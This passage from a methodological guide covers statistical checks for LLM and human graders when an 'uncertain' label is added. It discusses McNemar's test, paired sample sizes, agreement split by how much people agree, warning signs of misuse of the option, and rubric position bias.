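| Pass under forced choice | 20 | 170 | 50 | 240 |
| Total | 120 | 182 | 98 | 400 |

Sixty items lost the adverse label and 20 gained it. The adverse share of all items fell from 40% to 30%, but the adverse share of decided items hardly changed, at 39.7% (120 of 302).

McNemar's test checks whether such a difference could be due to chance. It uses only the items that changed, because items that fail under both forms or neither cannot show which form is stricter. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses it to compare prompts on the same programming problems. With b items losing the adverse label and c gaining it, the statistic is

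(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the form made no difference, a value of 20 or more would occur less than once in 100,000 tests. The ten-point fall has a margin of error of about four points.

Chance flips alone do not produce such a lopsided result, because between two runs of the same form, an item is as likely to lose the adverse label as to gain it. If a rerun of the old form had made nine items lose the label and eight gain it, the statistic would be only 0.06. Chance flips still make a real effect harder to detect, because they increase b + c without increasing the expected difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, variation between runs usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging several runs of each form can therefore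 help, but it helps little if the grader's verdicts rarely flip.

Judging the same items twice also reduces the number of items needed. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference that a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting:

smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × √(d/n)

Here d is the share of items that change and n is the number of items. With 400 items and a fifth of them changing, the formula gives 6.3 points. Detecting a ten-point fall would take about 157 items, compared with 350 per form when the two groups of judgments are independent. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a similar reduction across 40 pairs of models, with paired tests needing a median of 2.15 times fewer items.

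The test doesn't show whether the items that lost a fail label deserved it. To find out, experts can review the 80 items that changed, without seeing which form produced which label. If 45 of the 60 items that lost a fail label deserved it, the "uncertain" option removed three correct findings for every mistaken one. Another 50 items went from pass to "uncertain", and the effect of all 98 uncertain labels depends on the rule for counting them.

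### Agreement with people

The team should report an AI grader's agreement with people separately for items people agree on and items they disagree on. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Sonnet judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Five people had labeled each pair. The table shows agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

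| Items | Share of items | People with each other | Grader with the majority of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than four agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The grader was wrong on 11% of the items that people had found clear, even though overall it seems to agree with people as well as they agree with each other. Disputed items hide these errors in the overall agreement rate because almost any label on them matches someone's. If two people split between pass and fail, even a random choice of pass or fail will match one of them.

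The comparison is somewhat unfair to the grader, since the five people agree on the unanimous items by definition. A sixth person would also have disagreed with them now and then. A team can correct for this by grouping items by four people's labels and comparing both the fifth person and the grader with those four.

Separate reporting matters even more with a third option. Two graders may each mark 60 of 400 items "uncertain", but one may do so mostly on items where people disagree, and the other mostly on items where people agree on a definite label. The first is probably finding hard items, while the second is avoiding a judgment on easy ones.

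### Signs of trouble

| Sign | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Judges never choose the option | Its definition does not fit their doubts, or the instructions discourage it | Their labels on items with missing or conflicting evidence |
| Judges choose it on clear cases | People are saving effort, or the AI grader is reacting to the presence of an extra option | Whether use falls when every label requires a reason, or when the option has another name |
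| People choose it more late in a session | Fatigue and satisficing | Its share among each labeler's first and last ten items |
| The adverse share of decided items jumps | More passes than fails have become "uncertain", relative to their numbers | The table of movements, and expert labels for a sample of the uncertain items |
| Results depend on the option's place in the list | The grader favors certain positions | The same items with the labels in a different order |

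An unused option is a problem only if it is the right answer for some items. If a judge never chooses "can't tell" on 100 items with missing evidence, it probably chooses that option for fewer than 3% of such items in general. On a set of clear items, never choosing it would be correct.

When an AI grader chooses "Uncertain" on clear cases, the team should change one part of the prompt at a time. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* describes a test of this kind, in which one version of the prompt replaced the words "True", "False" and "Unknown" with lettered options and changed nothing else.

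A rise in "uncertain" answers late in the session points to fatigue only if the items are in random order. Otherwise, the last items may be harder. Krosnick and colleagues found this rise in household surveys. It shouldn't occur in an AI grader that judges each item in a new conversation. If it does, the requests may be sharing a context, or the provider may have changed the model during the test.

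A jump in the adverse share of decided items need not mean that judges have become stricter, as the mock trials showed.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that AI graders tend to prefer scores at certain positions in a rubric's list. For most models, a few random orders were enough to reduce the resulting error. With pass, fail and "uncertain", three orders can put each label in each position once. If the adverse rate varies widely across these orders, the team should average over them before comparing the two forms, and keep varying the order once the grader is in use.
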